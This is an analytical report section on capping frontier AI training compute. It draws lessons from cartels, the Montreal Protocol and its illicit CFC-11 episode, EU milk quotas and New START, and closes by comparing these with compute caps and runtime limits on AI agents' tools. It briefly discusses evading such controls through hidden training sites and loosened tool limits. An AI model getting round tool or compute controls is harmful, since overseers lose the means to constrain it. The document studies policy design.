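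Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. If both countries did verified safety research during the pause, it could last 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project's plan for an American–Chinese pause runs for five years, much longer than any of these. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the values each country places on winning or on safety are assumptions. The mechanism is more useful than the durations. The growing stock of chips shortens the warning, which suggests that a pause on training should come with a limit on new chips, as MIRI's draft treaty allows.

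### Deciding in advance when a limit ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for exit rules in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties stated what conditions would make their limits unnecessary. Their exit rules mainly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on training compute, and compares conditions for raising it. A good condition would track the real danger, be easy to check, leave governments some freedom and have worked before. The table gives Finke's ratings.

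| Raise or end the limit when... | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country invokes extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

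There is no agreed test for the condition that follows the danger most closely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a worldwide halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, but this describes the goal without saying how anyone would recognise it. Finke considers more concrete possibilities, such as a capable model that paid testers cannot trick into harmful answers, or one whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its inner workings, though none would be sufficient alone. Finke also expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition governments choose, regardless of its purpose, as computer exporters did when the test was whether fast machines were on sale.

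Under the proposed solution, the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drew up the conditions for raising the limit. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could catch up. MIRI's draft sets a notice period of 12 months.

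Under the plan, the limit would end after five years unless governments agreed to keep it, so a single reluctant power could end it by doing nothing. Companies could spend those years preparing for its expiry, as Finke acknowledges. The plan also covers only raising the limit. Even if efficiency improved just 2.5-fold a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall almost a hundredfold in five years, so governments would still have to meet, perhaps every year, to lower the limit.

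## Caps that lasted and what they had in common

The cases of cotton surpluses, treaty cruisers and smuggled chips are a biased sample of caps, because historians and reporters write mostly about limits that went wrong. A limit that holds for thirty years gives them little to write about. To find out whether caps usually fail, researchers have to collect many cases without selecting them by outcome. Nobody has done this perfectly, but economists have come fairly close with cartels.

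### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of producers who agree to limit output or fix prices so that they all earn more. Each member has a reason to cheat, because extra sales at the high price are very profitable. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compared studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s, some legal and others secret. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) added 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990.

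| Cartels studied | Number | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels between the world wars | 71 | 8.3 years (3.7 for the 28 that broke up before the war) |
| International cartels, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 years |
| US cartels prosecuted, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 years |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years |
| International cartels convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 years |
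| Case studies of 19 industries | 50 | 14 years |

In the 2006 survey's samples, about half of the cartels lasted less than five years, and between 12% and 37% lasted more than ten. A few very long-lived cartels, such as the De Beers diamond cartel, which lasted a century before its first breakdown, raise the average in the case studies, but the median is only six years.

The first row shows how much the choice of cases matters. The 28 interwar cartels that broke up before the Second World War lasted 3.7 years on average. The other 43, which were still running when the war ended them, must have averaged about 11. Counting only the cartels that broke up before the war would more than halve the estimated average duration. Other biases raise the estimate, since prosecutors rarely notice a cartel that collapses within months, and scholars like to write about industries with long histories of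 collusion. Some cartels also survived on paper with little effect on prices.

Cheating ended fewer cartels than economists once expected. Levenstein and Suslow found that new producers and disputes over how to share the limit were the most common causes of failure. In a later sample, antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the cartels, and cheating was the main cause in only six cases. The vitamin B6 cartel collapsed because Chinese producers outside it raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993.

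About a third of the 81 cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that punished members for cheating were more likely to break up, perhaps because a cartel mainly has to punish members when it is already in trouble.

As a rough base rate, half of such agreements fail within five to seven years and a sizeable minority last much longer. Compute caps could last longer than this because governments would enforce them, whereas cartels usually have to hide from the law. They could also fail sooner, because AI companies would probably earn less under a cap, while cartel members earn more under theirs.

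A cap can also last without working. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters wanted, and enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve the others. For example, Finke notes that none of the Biological Weapons Convention's 189 members has ever withdrawn, yet Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it.

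### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known success is a treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires each country to limit both its production and its consumption, with consumption calculated as production plus imports minus exports. Officials multiply the tonnage of each chemical by the damage a tonne does to ozone, so a company cannot escape the limit by switching to a more harmful CFC.

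Governments first agreed to halve the use of CFCs. In 1990 they decided to eliminate it by 2000 in developed countries, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The table shows the limits on consumption in developed countries, as a share of the 1986 level.

| Year | As signed in 1987 | After the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 0 |

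Computer makers pushed their export limit upwards, but the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals became stricter, partly because of its voting rule. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notice.

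Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade penalties. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to stop subsidising exports of equipment that would help non-members make CFCs. A non-member could escape the bans only by submitting data showing that it was obeying the limits anyway. According to *Montreal Protocol*, an encyclopedia article, the trade rules prevented companies from moving factories to non-members and exporting back to members. Some 197 parties eventually ratified the protocol, and none has left.

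Developing countries that used little of the chemicals received ten extra years and financial help. Since 1991 rich countries have paid into the Multilateral Fund, which supports factory conversions and training. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts its total grants at $4.5 billion, for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Under the treaty, a developing country that cannot comply because aid or technology has fallen short may notify the other members, who then suspend proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the case.

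Companies also had substitutes to sell. The first, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), damage ozone less, so members treated them as a temporary step and later restricted them too. Many users then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 members also agreed to cut HFCs, to 15% of a baseline by 2036 in most developed countries. Like cotton growers and shipbuilders, producers kept switching to substitutes, but each substitute was less harmful to ozone than the last, and governments extended the cap to cover them.

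The protocol has eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, but somebody broke it on a large scale. Production of one chemical, CFC-11, should have ended worldwide in 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen at a predictable rate, as old foam leaked the remaining gas and sunlight slowly destroyed it. In 2018 a team led by Steve Montzka of the US agency NOAA reported that the concentration had been falling more slowly than expected since 2013, so emissions must have increased.

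Scientists located much of the source with measuring stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The readings jumped when polluted air arrived, and computer models of the winds showed where that air had been. In 2019 researchers traced at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the area around them, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*. They concluded that the gas probably came from new production and that manufacturers had probably used it to make insulating foam.

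Emissions began to fall soon after the 2018 report. Science News reported that by 2019 they had returned to their 2008–2012 average, with eastern China accounting for about 60% of the drop. NOAA (2021) concluded that the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. The sources of the rest of the increase remained unclear, partly because few monitoring stations were close enough to other regions to detect their emissions. The Multilateral Fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to expand regional monitoring.

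Illegal producers operated for about five years before anyone reported them publicly. The treaty survived because the evidence stayed in the air, the violation was small compared with the original problem, and there was still time to correct it.

### Milk quotas in Europe

In the 1970s European dairy farmers received a guaranteed price well above the world level and produced far more milk than people wanted. The authorities bought the surplus. In 1984 European governments introduced milk quotas as a temporary measure, and kept them for 31 years.

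Each country had a milk quota, which it divided among its farmers. If the country exceeded its total, the farmers responsible paid a levy of €27.83 for every 100 kilograms of the excess. Under later rules, farmers who exceeded their own quotas paid nothing if their country stayed within its total. Enforcement was fairly simple because 97.6% of the quota covered milk that farmers delivered to dairies, which weighed it and kept records.

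In 2013/14 eight countries exceeded their milk quotas, by an amount equal to 1.0% of the milk the system covered, according to Wired-Gov's *Eight Member States exceeded their 2013/14 milk quota*. Compliance was good, but about 20 countries were below their quotas, 14 of them by more than 10%. By then the cap did not constrain most of Europe, which makes a limit much easier to keep. In *The end of milk quotas*, the British farmers' union NFU credits the quotas and the threat of the levy with helping to restrain production, though there is no Europe without quotas to compare with.

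EU governments decided in 2003 not to extend milk quotas beyond 2015, confirmed the date in 2008, and raised the limits by 1% a year to prepare farmers for a freer market. In 2014, deliveries rose 4.5%, faster than the limits and as much as in the previous five years combined. In the final quota year, twelve countries exceeded their quotas by a total of 2.94 million tonnes, about 2% of the EU's deliveries, and owed €818 million in levies, according to Agence Europe's *Twelve states exceed 2014-2015 milk quotas* (2015).

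After the quotas ended, the Netherlands, Ireland and Germany produced two-thirds of the growth in EU milk supply in the second half of 2015. The extra milk arrived when China was buying less and Russia had closed its market. Rural News Group (2016) reported that the European Commission was again buying butter and milk powder, and expected its powder stocks to reach at least 270,000 tonnes. The cap had lasted as long as governments intended, but they removed it before fully solving the problem it addressed. A compute cap with a fixed end date could cause a similar surge when it ends.

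### Limits on deployed nuclear warheads

From the early 1970s until 2026, a series of agreements limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the first START treaty capped deployed warheads, those ready for use on missiles and at bomber bases, at 6,000. A 2002 agreement lowered the cap to 2,200, and New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered it to 1,550. New START also limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

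The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. They carried out 328 before the pandemic halted the visits in 2020. Inspectors could check how many warheads a chosen missile carried, and both governments exchanged data and watched each other's bases by satellite. The count was still partly a convention, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and warheads in storage did not count.

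Inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but the limit roughly held. According to an American compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to Kyiv Independent, Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said that Russia was grossly violating it. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate when the United States faced several, RFE/RL (2026) reported. The administration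 wanted China included.

Both sides spoke of acting responsibly and negotiating a replacement, but CFR thought they seemed poised to deploy more weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiations for New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. Such a rapid increase was possible because the treaty did not limit stored warheads.

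Mistrust and the growth of a third country's arsenal ended these limits, much as outside producers and disputes over shares ended many cartels. A small violation and the loss of inspections did not end them.

### Which conditions recur

These three caps were chosen because they lasted, so they are as selective a sample as a list of failures. Some short-lived caps met the same conditions. The Washington naval treaty covered a few countries and large, easily counted ships, and the Iran deal had thorough inspections and relief from sanctions. The conditions probably help a cap last, but they do not guarantee it. The table compares the three caps with a cap on training compute and limits on an AI agent's tools.

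| Condition | CFCs | EU milk | Deployed warheads | Cap on training compute | Limits on an agent's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A few large chemical companies | Many farms, but far fewer dairies | Two countries | Very few chip makers, but many chip owners | One company running its own agents |
| Countable quantity | Tonnes, weighted by harm to ozone | Kilograms delivered | Warheads on missiles, and one per bomber | Chips are easy to count, FLOP much harder | Tools are easy to count, but one general tool can replace many |
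| Acceptable substitutes | HCFCs, then HFCs | None needed | None in the treaty | Existing and specialised models | Narrower tools, or free work inside a sandbox |
| Inspection | Reports, trade licences and air samples | Dairy records | Site visits until 2020, data exchanges and satellites | Possible at known sites, weak at small hidden ones | Automatic, if every call passes through the runtime |
| Compensation | Grants for developing countries | A high guaranteed price | An equal limit on the rival | Income from selling freed compute, under a research cap | Fewer requests for approval |
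| Penalties for outsiders | Trade bans | Barriers to imports | None | Refusal to sell chips | No outsiders to penalise |

On paper, a compute cap meets the conditions that lasting caps shared fairly well. It would even have an advantage over the Montreal Protocol in dealing with outsiders, because a country that cannot buy advanced AI chips would find them much harder to make than CFCs. But a compute cap also differs from the caps that lasted in several ways that matter more than the number of conditions it meets.

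One difference between the Montreal Protocol's CFC limits and a compute cap is the unit. A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987, so a limit in kilograms still allows the same amount of damage, whereas the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year. A voting rule like the protocol's would help regulators lower a compute cap without negotiating a new treaty, but under that rule a new limit would take effect only after six months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers would by then be getting about 2.4 times as much from each FLOP. CFC limits also needed no further cuts once they reached zero, but few people propose banning all training.

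Substitutes may be an even larger difference. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food, so a safer gas could satisfy them. AI companies want capability itself, and a substitute that gave them the same capability with less compute would bring back the danger the cap was meant to prevent. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold are closer to a safe replacement, but they would not satisfy a company that wants a model able to do most kinds of work.

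Regulators would also have much less time to correct a mistake with AI. Five years of illegal CFC-11 production slowed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, while a hidden site could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. A training run leaves nothing in the air that a station in another country could measure, so inspectors would have to find the site or hear about it from someone who worked there.

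Compensating AI companies for accepting a cap would also be expensive. The ozone fund has given out $4.5 billion in grants over more than thirty years, which is less than twice the value of the Nvidia servers that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted. Grants on that scale would probably not persuade leading AI companies, so governments would have to rely more on equal limits for rivals or on penalties.

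Tool restrictions are more like milk quotas than like a treaty. Farmers had to sell nearly all their milk through dairies, which measured it, and a well-built runtime can likewise check every tool call. A company can also restrict tools without a foreign government's agreement. But a farmer who exceeded the quota could owe money, while a company that loosens its own rules usually pays nothing unless the agent causes harm. The company also gains from raising its own limit, so the limit may depend on an outside auditor, insurer or customer that can make it expensive to loosen.
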